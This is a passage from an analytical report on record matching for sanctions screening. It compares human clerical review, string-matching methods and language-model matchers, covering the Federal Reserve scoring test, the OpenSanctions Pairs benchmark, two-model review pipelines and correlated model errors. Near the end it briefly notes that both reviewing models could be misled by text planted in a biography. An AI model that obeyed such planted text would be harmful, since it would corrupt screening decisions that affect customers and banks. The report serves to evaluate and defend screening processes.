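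Matchability can miss a true match, because it comes from the same model as the scores. The framework treats a record with a matchability below 5% as having no match and puts it in the least ambiguous group. The record of a listed person who has changed several details would look the same. Doidge and colleagues note that clerical review is generally better at finding false matches than missed ones. True pairs with badly conflicting data lie among a huge number of non-matches, and nobody submits them for review.

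The test used the known answers in place of reviewers' decisions, so it included no reviewer mistakes. Lam and colleagues expect real reviewers to err most on ambiguous records, which are the ones the framework sends them.

### How far reviewers agree

In *A Simple Sampling Method for Estimating the Accuracy of Large Scale Record Linkage Projects*, Boyd, Guiver and colleagues asked seven people to judge pairs of artificial records with names, birth dates and addresses. Each person saw 100 pairs from each of 31 score ranges. The Fleiss kappa for their agreement was 0.601.

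Kappa measures how far agreement between reviewers exceeds what chance would produce. It equals (P − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where P is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two reviewers each call half of all pairs matches, guessing at that rate would produce 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.6 means that they agree on 80% of pairs. If two bank analysts each clear 99% of their alerts, guessing at that rate would produce 98% agreement, so analysts who agree on 98% of alerts may have a kappa of about zero.

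Boyd and colleagues describe 0.601 as good agreement, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong. The records were artificial, so the right answers were known, and the reviewers had recognised too few of the true matches among low-scoring pairs. All seven erred in the same direction, so a majority vote would not have corrected the error. They could see each pair's match weight and may have trusted a low one too much. The reviewers themselves blamed the small number of fields and the build-up of errors within the same record.

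Written rules do not remove disagreement either. In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records* (Sorsavanh, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three trained reviewers used 21 criteria to find duplicates among 20,433 child health records from Laos. They found 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matching records, then settled on 3,191 after discussion. Each reviewer had therefore accepted at least 49 records that the group rejected, and one had accepted at least 218.

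Discussion between reviewers cannot overcome a limit in one of the criteria. Many Lao babies enter the system under a placeholder such as Eanoi, a nickname meaning "baby" that appears about 500 times, and receive a permanent name later. The criterion therefore treats two records as one child if the birth date, sex, village and both parents' names agree, even when the child's name differs. Same-sex twins also meet this criterion, so a reviewer who follows it correctly will merge their records. However carefully reviewers compare those six fields, they cannot tell a twin from a renamed baby.

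Reviewers also seem to disagree more when they have fewer fields to compare. In *Manual Evaluation of Record Linkage Algorithm Performance in Four Real-World Datasets*, two reviewers judged each pair in four sets of at least 15,000 pairs, drawn mostly from Indiana health records, and a third broke ties. The first two disagreed on 1.8% to 13.6% of the pairs, depending on the set. They disagreed most on links to a national death register, whose data were fairly complete but had fewer fields. One reviewer disagreed with the other on 59% of the pairs they judged in that set, possibly by clicking the wrong button, so that reviewer alone may account for part of the 13.6%.

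Such outliers are common enough to matter. In *Designing a standard protocol for manually reviewing patient data demographics*, fifteen people judged 200 pairs. They were unanimous on 155, and outlying judgments accounted for 40 of the 45 disagreements. A second reviewer and a tie-breaker can catch such errors but would not help with the twins.

*A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review* (Gupta, Kasthurirathne and colleagues, 2022) recommends that reviewers train on pairs with known answers. It also recommends that studies report reviewers' cultural backgrounds, because a team that knows only one naming tradition may misjudge names from others. It cites research in which people rejected 15–37% of the links that software had made, but that range doesn't show how often the rejections were correct.

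In *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review*, Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026) examined what reviewers rely on. The six researchers judged several samples of difficult pairs themselves, without knowing the answers. Each sample held 100 true matches and 100 non-matches, but the samples differed in the variety of their agreement patterns and in which identifiers the reviewers could see. The choice of identifiers mattered more for informed decisions than the variety of patterns. Covering many patterns, as Lam and colleagues tried to do, still makes sense for estimating error rates, but it will not make a hard pair easier to judge.

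The reviewers also seemed to rely on mental models, their own ideas of what a match or a non-match looks like. These work well on typical cases, but a reviewer who pictures a match as the same name with one typing error may reject an unfamiliar transliteration and accept two cousins as the same person. Bank analysts may be more prone to such errors than the researchers were. Half of the pairs in each sample were matches, whereas an analyst who has cleared hundreds of alerts in a row knows what a false alarm looks like but may never have seen a true match.

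### When a second look adds nothing

Resnick, in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, objects to the review zone itself because it is unclear that a person can judge a pair better than the match weight does unless the review brings new data. If the weight is right, it already accounts for all the evidence in the compared fields, and a bank that pays for a review of the same fields only replaces an abstention with a guess. For example, if customers with two agreeing names have a 45% chance of being a match, a reviewer who sees only those names will be wrong 55% of the time if he calls them all matches and 45% of the time if he calls them all non-matches.

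Weights are often wrong, however, and software compares fields crudely. *Linkage, Evaluation and Analysis of National Electronic Healthcare Data* points out that a person can recognise Liz and Elizabeth as the same name where a computer would discard the pair. Anyone familiar with Arabic names can do the same for Samir and Sameer. This advantage comes from the reviewer's general knowledge, which software can acquire. Boyd and colleagues turned one reviewer's judgments on real administrative records into automatic rules, which estimated the quality of the linkage as well as the human reviewers did. Language models may narrow the gap further because they are trained on text with many spellings of many names.

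The better reply to Resnick is that reviewers can find more identifiers. Doidge and colleagues say that people outperform algorithms only when they have sufficient or supplementary data, such as original handwritten records. Newcombe's team had such data in the 1950s, when it went back to the registration forms. In *Linking data on women in public family law court proceedings*, which joined court records to mental health records in South London, reviewers of doubtful links read anonymised clinical notes and information about the court case and the children involved. But Boyd and colleagues report that reviewers usually have only the information the software has already used, and that they frequently go by instinct.

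New evidence must also be reliable enough to change the decision. With the earlier costs of £2,000 for a false match and £100,000 for a missed one, the bank would treat the customer at 45% as the listed man without more evidence, at an expected cost of £1,100. Suppose that the list gives a full date of birth and a reviewer finds the customer's date in an old file, where one date in twenty is wrong. Even if the dates conflict, treating him as a match is still cheaper than clearing him, so checking the file would not change the bank's decision.

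A birth certificate might be wrong for only one listed person in a thousand. In that case, clearing him would be cheaper if the dates conflicted. Averaged over both outcomes, the cost drops from £1,100 to about £45.

Reviewers sometimes remain unsure, so they need a way to record doubt as much as software does. In *Data mining technique for identifying mortality patterns in a pulmonary tuberculosis cohort*, reviewers of grey-area pairs could consult the address as well as the names and birth dates behind the score. If they were still in doubt, they classed the pair as a non-match. The researchers considered this the conservative choice, but at a bank it would clear every customer whose identity remained unclear. The Indiana reviewers could record their doubt on a four-point scale from "certain nonmatch" to "certain match".

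Escalation therefore helps when the next person has evidence, time or authority that the first decision lacked. Mr Haddad's investigator could ask for a birth certificate. Time matters most for records with several plausible candidates. Lam and colleagues observe that these take reviewers much longer than records with one clearly best candidate, so an analyst with a fixed number of minutes per alert will probably do worst on them. The Bank of Scotland case needed someone with the authority to interpret the sanctions and restrict the account.

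Even a senior investigator can usually gather more evidence only about the bank's customer, such as a passport, and not about the listed person. The customer's documents cannot supply details missing from the list entry, so someone has to decide what happens to the account while the match remains uncertain.

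## The Federal Reserve test: scores that leave almost no middle

A bank could use the older method with little change if a language model scored each pair from 0 to 100, by setting its two thresholds on those scores. Allen and Hatfield had eight models score pairs this way in 2025. The models distinguished similar names far better than string-matching software did, but they gave few pairs a score in the middle.

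### The pairs and the question

Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as they stood in March 2025. They compared each of these 689 strings with four others, which made 2,756 comparisons for each model.

| Case | Compared with "Mellat Insurance Company" | Compared with "Via Lorenzo Rocci 14" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | The same name | The same address | Match |
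| Near-match | Mellat Ins. Co. | Via L. Rocci, No. 14 | Match |
| Near non-match | Mellot Insurance Corp. | Via Lorenzo Ricci 12 | Non-match |
| Unrelated | A random other name | A random other address | Non-match |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was not in the main comparison, generated the strings for the two middle rows. It generated them in batches of about 25, one country at a time, so that Allen and Hatfield could check them.

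The Federal Reserve test used a larger and a smaller model from each of four developers: Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Mistral Large and Mistral Small from Mistral AI, and Nova Pro and Nova Micro from Amazon. Each prompt contained a few examples of likely matches and non-matches, followed by one pair for the model to score with a single whole number. A score of 100 meant complete certainty that the two strings stood for the same name or address, and 0 meant complete certainty that they did not. The prompt did not define the scores in between. Leaving out the examples, or adding worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, made almost no difference to accuracy.

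The string methods also scored pairs from 0 to 100. One counts single-character changes, and another, Jaro-Winkler, counts shared characters and gives extra weight to the start of the string. Two more compare words regardless of order. The strongest, the weighted ratio, chooses among several such methods according to the lengths of the strings. Allen and Hatfield wrote 54 replacement rules, such as "ltd" to "limited", to help the string methods with common abbreviations.

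The address in the table shows why these methods struggle. "Via Lorenzo Ricci 12" is a different address from "Via Lorenzo Rocci 14", but it is only two character changes away, so counting changes gives it a similarity of 90. "Via L. Rocci, No. 14" is the same address written differently, but it is eleven changes away and scores 45. Any threshold low enough to accept the right address would also accept the wrong one.

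### Fewer errors at every threshold

Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models made 92% fewer false matches than the weighted ratio and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models also found 11% more but made 80% fewer false matches. Allen and Hatfield call the two groups comparable, but by these figures the smaller models made two and a half times as many false matches as the larger ones.

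The models' lead in finding true matches depended heavily on how well the researchers prepared the text. The models found 40% more true matches than the average string method did on unprepared text. Applying the replacement rules reduced this lead to about 17%, so more than half of it came from knowing abbreviations that a short list can supply. The models' lead in avoiding false matches hardly changed, because replacement rules don't help string methods distinguish Rocci from Ricci when most of the other characters agree.

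When Allen and Hatfield raised the threshold from 80 to 95, the string methods made fewer false matches but lost many true ones. The models' results barely changed, because the models scored most near-matches between 90 and 100 and most near non-matches between 0 and 10. The string methods' scores were spread much more evenly.

Allen and Hatfield see a practical advantage in this, since a bank could choose a very high threshold and still find nearly as many matches. But the bank also loses a control. Normally, a bank that worries about missed matches can lower its threshold and pay for more reviews. With these scores, moving from 95 to 80 would bring in few extra pairs, and a review zone from 10 to 90 would hold few as well. Raising the threshold doesn't help much against false matches either. Precision, the share of accepted pairs that are true matches, stayed about the same as the threshold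 rose, which suggests that most of the wrongly accepted pairs had scores above 95 too. (If precision was already very high, the averages could hide the removal of a few errors.)

### Where the middle went

Some of the clustering probably comes from the test itself. Its designers paired the original with either a variant of it or a different string, so a model that recognises "Via L. Rocci, No. 14" as an ordinary abbreviation has good reason to answer 100. The test has no pairs like Mr Haddad and the arms dealer, where the details on file are not enough to decide whether the two match.

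The test is also narrower than the decision a bank must make. It counts two identical company names as a match, whereas OFSI would call them only a name match, because two companies can share a name. A score of 100 can therefore be correct for the names but much too high as the probability that the bank's customer is the listed company. The test also counts "Mellot Insurance Corp." as a non-match, although one changed vowel could be a typing error or another transliteration. The name on the passport in the Bank of Scotland case differed from the sanctions list by similar spelling changes. A model that scored all such small differences near 0 might have cleared that customer with high confidence.

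Asking for a number may also push scores towards the extremes. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been unsure. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it had the option of abstaining, and in 80% when it had to give a number, usually by choosing the top of a five-point scale. If the models in the Federal Reserve test behaved the same way, some of their extreme scores hid doubt that they would have expressed in words. Allen and Hatfield did not ask for verbal answers, so we can't tell from their data how often this happened.

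### Are the extreme scores justified?

If the evidence in most pairs is decisive, a calibrated matcher that is nearly always right should score most of them near 0 or 100. Giving many of them middling scores would only waste reviewers' time. The important measures are how many true matches score near 0 and how many non-matches score near 100.

Suppose a model gives 98% of true matches a score of 90 to 100, 1% a score of 0 to 10, and the remaining 1% a score in between. For non-matches, it gives 98% a score of 0 to 10 and 1% a score of 90 to 100. The table compares its performance on a test where half the pairs are matches, as in the Federal Reserve's, with its performance on a queue of 10,000 alerts that contains 100 true matches.

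| Score | True matches in the queue | Non-matches in the queue | Share of matches in the queue | Share of matches in a half-and-half test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 98 | 99 | 50% | 99% |
| 11–89 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 50% |
| 0–10 | 1 | 9,702 | 0.01% | 1% |

In the queue, a score of 90 or more is right only half the time, so people must review the pairs with high scores as well as those in the middle. The pairs with low scores look much safer. Using the earlier costs of £20 for a review and £100,000 for a missed match, clearing one of them without review costs about £10 on average. The bank would do well to clear these pairs automatically, which would leave people 297 alerts to review instead of 10,000.

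The margin is thin, though. If the model gave a low score to two of the hundred true matches instead of one, the expected cost of clearing a pair would rise to about £21, slightly more than the cost of a review. People would then have to check all 9,700 low-scoring alerts to find those two, because the scores would not distinguish them from the rest. For each model in the Federal Reserve test, 2% of the true matches would be about 28 pairs. Allen and Hatfield do not report how many errors fell at either end of the scale, so a bank cannot tell from their results whether clearing the models' low-scoring pairs would cost less than reviewing them.

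In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small older language model, to match several kinds of records. Its scores were also nearly all very low or very high. On citations it made few errors, and its stated probabilities differed from the actual match rates by only about 0.4 percentage points on average. Kamsteeg and colleagues accept that such a model can be justifiably confident. On company records it made many more mistakes, but its scores were just as extreme and the average gap was 5.5 points. Even the smaller gap does not prove that a bank can clear low-scoring pairs, because an average is a poor measure of errors as rare as one in 5,000, the rate at which a review becomes worthwhile.

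Models sometimes make errors with almost full confidence. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, asked models whether a French company record belonged to a group of records already linked together. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the word "yes", rather than asking it to state a number. In groups of eight or more records, 90% of the decisions by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had a probability of at least 0.9999, and so did 83% of its wrong decisions. A bank that reviewed only the decisions below 0.9999 would have missed most of the errors. The test used deliberately confusing companies, so the error rate would be lower on ordinary records, but alert queues are full of near-identical names.

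Some matching tasks produce less extreme scores. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) had models match the garbled merchant names on payment records to lists of candidates. When two models had to choose the same merchant, raising the required confidence from 0.70 to 0.95 cut accepted matches from 1,100 to 467, so many scores lay between those values. A narrow review zone from 0.80 to 0.86 contained 17 of 2,000 records for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 150 for Muse Glimmer 30B. Requiring the two models to agree left 367 for review.

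The missed matches were the harder problem. An expert had found a match in 46 of the 695 cases where both models found none. Both models had rejected every candidate outright in these cases, so the errors remained even when the researchers removed the confidence threshold. Widening the review zone would not have sent these cases to a person.

### The model in the clerk's place

The models in the Federal Reserve test took almost half a second per pair. For a thousand alerts that is under eight minutes, but comparing a million customers with a thousand list entries, one pair at a time, would take about 14 years. The cascade that Allen and Hatfield propose to save time has four steps:

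1. If the two strings are identical, the score is 100.
2. If the weighted ratio is below 45, the score is 0.
3. If the weighted ratio is above 98, the score is 100.
4. Otherwise, a language model gives the score.

On 400 pairs, the cascade cut the larger models' average time from 180 seconds to 99, and to 49 with the fastest of them. Accuracy barely changed. Allen and Hatfield chose the bounds of 45 and 98 from results on their own data, so a bank would have to find its own bounds. A bank would probably also save less time, because half of the pairs in the main test were identical or unrelated, and a bank's broad search removes most unrelated pairs before an alert exists.

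Like the Fellegi-Sunter method, the cascade has two thresholds with a zone of doubtful pairs between them, but a model reviews those pairs instead of a clerk. A clerk could answer "don't know" or ask for a passport, whereas the model must return a number based on the same two strings that the software has already compared. Resnick's objection to a second look at the same evidence applies here too, though the models often interpreted the strings better than the software did. They recognised abbreviations, and Allen and Hatfield think they have even learned the basic street layout of many large cities. This is an advantage over counting characters, but it cannot show which of two companies with the same name is the listed one.

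Allen and Hatfield expect false matches to trigger manual reviews, so people would presumably still check the pairs that the model accepts. Nobody would look again at the pairs it scores near 0. The model would therefore replace people in deciding which alerts to clear. Missed matches occur at that step, so its low scores would need the most checking. The cascade lacks a second model reviewer like the one at OpenSanctions, which sends a pair back to a person when it disagrees.

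The string stage can reject true matches before they reach the language model. A name in Cyrillic letters shares almost no characters with the same name in Latin letters, so a string comparison would score the pair far below 45 and the cascade would reject it, even though a language model that reads both scripts might have recognised the name.

### Names and models outside the test

The test could not reveal that problem because all its strings came from ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Allen and Hatfield chose countries whose data they felt able to check. They note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on OFAC's lists, so the sample left out much of the hardest material. It also left out personal names, because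 many listed names are phonetic transliterations. Each comparison used a name or an address but not both, so the test does not show how a model would weigh a matching name against a conflicting address.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with models from late 2026. The closest later studies used newer models but asked for a decision instead of a score, so they can't show whether scores still cluster at the ends of the scale. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on watchlist records, including those of organisations. Huyut had three open models clear or escalate alerts on people.

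Evidence from other tasks suggests that calibration now varies by model. On the general questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4, which the Federal Reserve tested, but 10 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7 for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models questions about financial documents and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. With only the relevant documents to read, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 95% of those were right. It gave another 20 a confidence between 80 and 89, and 65% of those were right. The grading software sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, so both models' accuracy may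 be somewhat higher.

A reviewer could use Fable 5's scores to decide which answers to check first, but GPT-5.6-sol's scores would have put every answer in the same group. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking for this difference before using stated confidence. If the scores cluster near the top, it advises against using them to make fine distinctions. If they are spread out and higher scores go with more correct answers on new data, it allows using them for ranking, but not as calibrated probabilities. A bank could run that check on past alerts with known outcomes before setting any threshold, provided the sample included enough true matches to show how the model scored them.

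## OpenSanctions: a benchmark without "unsure" and a pipeline with two reviewers

In OpenSanctions Pairs, the largest public test on watchlist records, models could answer only "positive" or "negative", whereas those in the Federal Reserve test could have answered 50 to express doubt. Smith and colleagues built the benchmark from records that OpenSanctions had compared while combining official lists from many countries. OpenSanctions now uses language models to make these comparisons, in a process that allows for some uncertainty.

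### What an F1 of 98.95% measures

OpenSanctions Pairs contains 755,540 pairs of records, each labelled as a match or non-match. The records come from 293 sources and describe about a million entities, including about 320,000 people, 48,000 companies and 47,000 organisations. A record can hold several names, birth dates, addresses and identity numbers, so a model has much more information than the single name or address in the Federal Reserve test.

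Smith and colleagues compare matchers by their F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of true matches that a matcher finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The rule that OpenSanctions had used in production, a statistical formula with 18 features, had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 99.4%, for an F1 of 91.3%. GPT-4o had the highest F1, 98.95%. Their error rates differed more, with the rule wrong on 14.5% of the pairs and GPT-4o on 1.6%.

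The rule's 91.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because 76.9% of the pairs are matches. A program that always answered "match" would have 76.9% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 87%.

Obvious matches can also raise every matcher's F1. Suppose a third of all pairs were matches so obvious that every matcher got them right. On the remaining pairs, GPT-4o would still score about 98%, compared with about 86% for the rule and about 79% for always answering "match", so its lead would not come from the easy pairs.

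For a bank, the main weakness of F1 is that it does not count the non-matches a matcher correctly rejects, although rejecting non-matches is most of the work.

### Two men named Khalid Mehmood

Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two different men named Khalid Mehmood. One lives in Lahore and his father is Muhammad Khan. The other lives in Attock and his father is Haji Muhammad. Their national identity numbers differ, but the rule gave the pair a score of 0.98.

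The list of features in OpenSanctions' *Matching algorithms JSON* helps explain the score. The rule gives its largest weight, 0.91, to an identical name and 0.75 to the share of words two names have in common. It does not account for how common a name is. Matching identity numbers count slightly toward a match, but differing numbers do not count against one, and the father's name is not a feature. The rule therefore had almost no way to use the strongest evidence against a match.

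The older method shows how much that evidence should count. If 0.98 were a probability, the odds of a match would be 49 to 1. If two records of the same man show different identity numbers only once in a thousand cases, the conflict divides those odds by about 1,000, which leaves a probability of 4.7%. The difference between the fathers' names is weaker evidence than it seems, because Haji is often an honorific for a man who has made the pilgrimage to Mecca, and "Haji Muhammad" could conceivably be Muhammad Khan. If such a difference appears in one true match in ten, it further reduces the probability to about 0.5%.

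OpenSanctions no longer recommends the rule. According to its *Tuning the matching algorithm*, the default since December 2025 has been a newer method that penalises more kinds of conflict and counts a score of 0.7 or more as a match. Smith and colleagues set the old rule's threshold at 0.15 after tuning it on 2,000 pairs. A threshold that low makes sense when three in four pairs are matches, but it also causes many of the rule's false matches. The rule would have matched the two Khalid Mehmoods at any reasonable threshold.

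However, the rule produced a score, so a user could have set two thresholds and sent the pairs that scored between them to a person. This was not possible with the language models' answers.

### Where the doubtful pairs went

OpenSanctions' analysts use software that stores each judgement as same, not the same, or undecided, according to the *nomenklatura* page on PyPI. OpenSanctions derives its published pairs from these judgements but uses only the first two labels. The benchmark therefore cannot include pairs marked undecided, which would be the best test of whether a model abstains when it should.

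The benchmark probably still includes some doubtful pairs with definite labels. OpenSanctions' *How we deduplicate companies and people across data sources* (2021) describes analysts who compared two records and sometimes searched the web before deciding, whereas the models saw only the records. When the records were not enough to decide, "unsure" was the right answer for a model, but the format required a guess, which was then graded against a label based on what the analyst had found elsewhere.

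The labels can also be wrong. In 2021, OpenSanctions could infer 300,000 non-matches by assuming that certain sources, such as the US sanctions list, never list the same person twice. If one of these sources contained a duplicate and the benchmark included the inferred label, a model that recognised the duplicate would lose marks. Smith and colleagues accept that some disagreements between models and labels may reflect uncertain labels.

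Their default prompt further discourages doubt. It instructs the model to look for conflicts instead of similarities, not to treat missing information as evidence of a difference, and to answer "match" unless it has proof of a difference. The model would therefore match Samir Haddad, the pharmacist from Leeds, to the arms dealer, because the names are variants, the birth years are the same and nothing in the two records conflicts.

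That default is reasonable in the benchmark, where more than three-quarters of the pairs are matches. It suits a bank badly, partly because true matches are rare there and partly because a bank may have little information to compare. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) contrasts merging lists, where birth dates and identity numbers are often available, with screening, where a firm may have only a name and perhaps a country. Records with so little in them are unlikely to conflict, so the less a bank knew about a customer, the more likely this prompt would be to produce a match.

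### Nearly the same F1, opposite errors

The table shows some of the results with the default prompt. The last column is calculated from the shares of correct and incorrect decisions that Smith and colleagues report.

| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F1 | Non-matches wrongly accepted (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rule | 84.46% | 99.42% | 91.33% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.77% | 99.44% | 92.68% | 49% |
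| GPT-5 Nano | 91.77% | 98.99% | 95.24% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.37% | 98.69% | 98.53% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.78% | 99.11% | 98.95% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.00% | 96.05% | 97.50% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.11% | 92.05% | 95.45% | 3% |

GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same F1, but a bank would have very different experiences with them. Suppose that their error rates carried over to a queue of 10,000 alerts with 100 true matches, and that people reviewed every alert the model called a match. GPT-5 Nano would send about 3,000 alerts to review and miss one listed person. Claude Opus 4.5 would send only about 350 but miss eight. At the earlier costs of £20 for a review and £100,000 for a missed match, the total would be about £160,000 with GPT-5 Nano and £800,000 with Claude Opus 4.5. (The small gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Pro means little, since Smith and colleagues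 tested GPT-5.2 Pro on only 800 pairs.)

Smith and colleagues trace many of the models' missed matches to small discrepancies in a date or an identity number. The prompt emphasized conflicts, which may have led the models to give too much weight to these discrepancies. The models missed other matches because the names were written in different scripts.

The prompt's wording can also shift errors from one kind to the other. Smith and colleagues used a program to rewrite the prompt and keep the version that worked best on 200 pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, this raised F1 from 94.1% to 95.9%. Wrongly accepted non-matches fell from about 37% to about 6%, but missed matches rose from 1.3% to 6%. The rewritten prompt for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, another open model, kept the instruction to answer "match" if there were no conflicts but no longer required proof of a difference.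 That model's missed matches rose from 0.7% to 2.1%.

The prompt therefore acted partly as a threshold, but with no numerical scale for adjusting it. A bank that chose its prompt by F1 could more than quadruple its missed matches and count the change as an improvement.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the matching of single pairs is approaching a practical ceiling, and that research should turn to other parts of the process, including review that takes uncertainty into account. The ceiling applies to fairly full records with definite labels. Their call to account for uncertainty fits the results well, because a third answer, "unsure", could have caught some of the errors that became confident decisions when only two answers were allowed.

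### One model decides, another objects

OpenSanctions describes a process that begins with conventional name matching, which finds pairs with enough structured evidence to be worth examining. One language model, acting as an analyst, then decides whether the two records describe the same person or organisation. A second, acting as a senior reviewer, looks for reasons to distrust that decision. If the models disagree, the pair goes back to a human.

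Both models use written instructions specific to the type of list. The instructions for terrorist groups include a warning against merging the Real IRA, the Provisional IRA and the Continuity IRA. Those for senior politicians include a warning that the CIA's list of world leaders is often out of date.

In one case, the two records had the same name in Chinese characters, the same month of birth and the same ethnicity. The first model proposed a merge. The second flagged a conflict because one record described a delegate to the National People's Congress for Ningxia and the other a delegate for Gansu, and the pair went to a person. This was a good use of escalation because the conflict is strong evidence, but not proof, that the records describe different people. A delegate represents one province at a time but can represent another in a later congress.

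The model had a different sort of success with the Austrian records from Schlins and Schruns. It told the two substitute councillors apart by using general knowledge to treat the place names as separate villages instead of alternative spellings. OpenSanctions does not mention any disagreement.

The same reasoning can fail when someone changes jobs. OpenSanctions has seen models struggle with the idea that a minister of defence can later become prime minister, because the jobs are "very different". Different offices are good evidence against a match when the posts are local and held at the same time, but poor evidence when one post commonly leads to the other. A model needs the dates and some knowledge of political careers to tell these cases apart.

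The arrangement has clear benefits for OpenSanctions. Before it used the models, people could not get through the long tail of plausible duplicates, so many pairs would otherwise have gone undecided. A wrong merge is also fairly easy to correct, since OpenSanctions keeps the original records and can separate them again. A bank's mistake is harder to put right, because the customer may have spent weeks without money before the account is unfrozen.

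OpenSanctions does not have analysts check merges on which both models agree, but it is more cautious with text extraction. According to its article *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction*, analysts check all the data that models extract from documents, because the models occasionally invent a birth date or a relative.

### What disagreement catches

When two models can answer only "match" or "non-match", a disagreement means that exactly one of them is wrong, so it is a good reason to ask a person. But when both models are wrong, they always agree. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, two mistaken models can choose different ones, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they chose the same one far more often than chance would predict, especially if both were accurate or came from the same developer.

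How many errors get through depends on each model's error rate and on how far the errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

share on which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose that one model wrongly accepts 10% of the non-matches and the other 5%.

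| Relation between the errors | Both wrong, no review | One wrong, sent to a person | Better model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 14% | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 2.1% | 10.7% | 57% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The number of reviews falls as the two models' errors overlap more. A bank that saw fewer disagreements after changing one model might think the pair had improved, when the models had only started making the same mistakes.

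The middle row is close to what Gorbett and colleagues found when they had 15 open models judge whether statements were true. After correcting for a tendency to say yes, they found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors. On three of the five datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. These figures may be too high for OpenSanctions, because the statements were not watchlist records and the models judged them without step-by-step reasoning. The closest evidence on record matching is the merchant test by Huang and colleagues, where two models also missed some of the same true matches.

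Taking the second model from another developer made little difference to shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested it with simple classifiers that used the models' internal activity instead of their answers. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied far more between pairs for other reasons, from 0.5% to 29%, so a bank would do better to choose its second model for accuracy than for its developer.

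Adding more models also helps only to a limited extent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models that judged how statements related to each other. A panel of k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is 2.2 for these nine. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or about 5%. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. In about half of the wrong answers on those items, the models reported a contradiction that was not there. The mistake about ministers is of this kind, and if two models both made it, one politician would be left with two records and nobody would be asked about them.

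Giving the second model a different job may help, because a model that looks for objections could notice what the first overlooked. But the two still share the same records and much of the same training, and both could be misled by an error in the written instructions or by text planted in a biography, a danger that OpenSanctions itself raises. It also matters whether the second model sees the first one's answer, because a model that reads a persuasive explanation first may be more inclined to accept it. OpenSanctions says that the two assess each pair independently, but also that the second examines the proposed decision. A model told to object may also send too many sound decisions back to people.

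Asking each question in two opposite forms would expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues give models a statement and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. For a watchlist, these could be "the records describe the same person" and "the records describe different people". If two models each accept both statements, they share an error that a bank can count without knowing the right answer. In an example with 100 such pairs, both models accept the false statement in ten, and the check finds the six in which they also accept the true one. It misses the other four, in which both models are consistently wrong, as they would be if both classified the defence minister and the prime minister as different people.

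### Why agreement is not a probability

Two models that agree are more likely to be right than two that don't, but their agreement doesn't provide a probability to compare with a threshold. If the pair of models with a correlation of 0.25 together accept 95% of the true matches, about 99% of their agreed matches would be right in a collection like the benchmark, where 77% of the pairs are matches. In a queue where one alert in a hundred is a match, only about 31% would be right.

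Agreement between models also doesn't show how strong the evidence for a match is. Two models might both answer "match" for records that share a passport number, which almost certainly belong to one person, and for records that share only a common name, which may well not. A bank that knows only that the models agreed has to treat both pairs alike. With match weights, it can accept the first pair and review the second.

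Asking one model the same question repeatedly produces a finer scale, but that scale may not be trustworthy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests that asked models each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts for 77% of difficult science questions, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. The questions and models differ from those in watchlist work, but the result is a reason not to treat "80% of attempts" as "80% likely".

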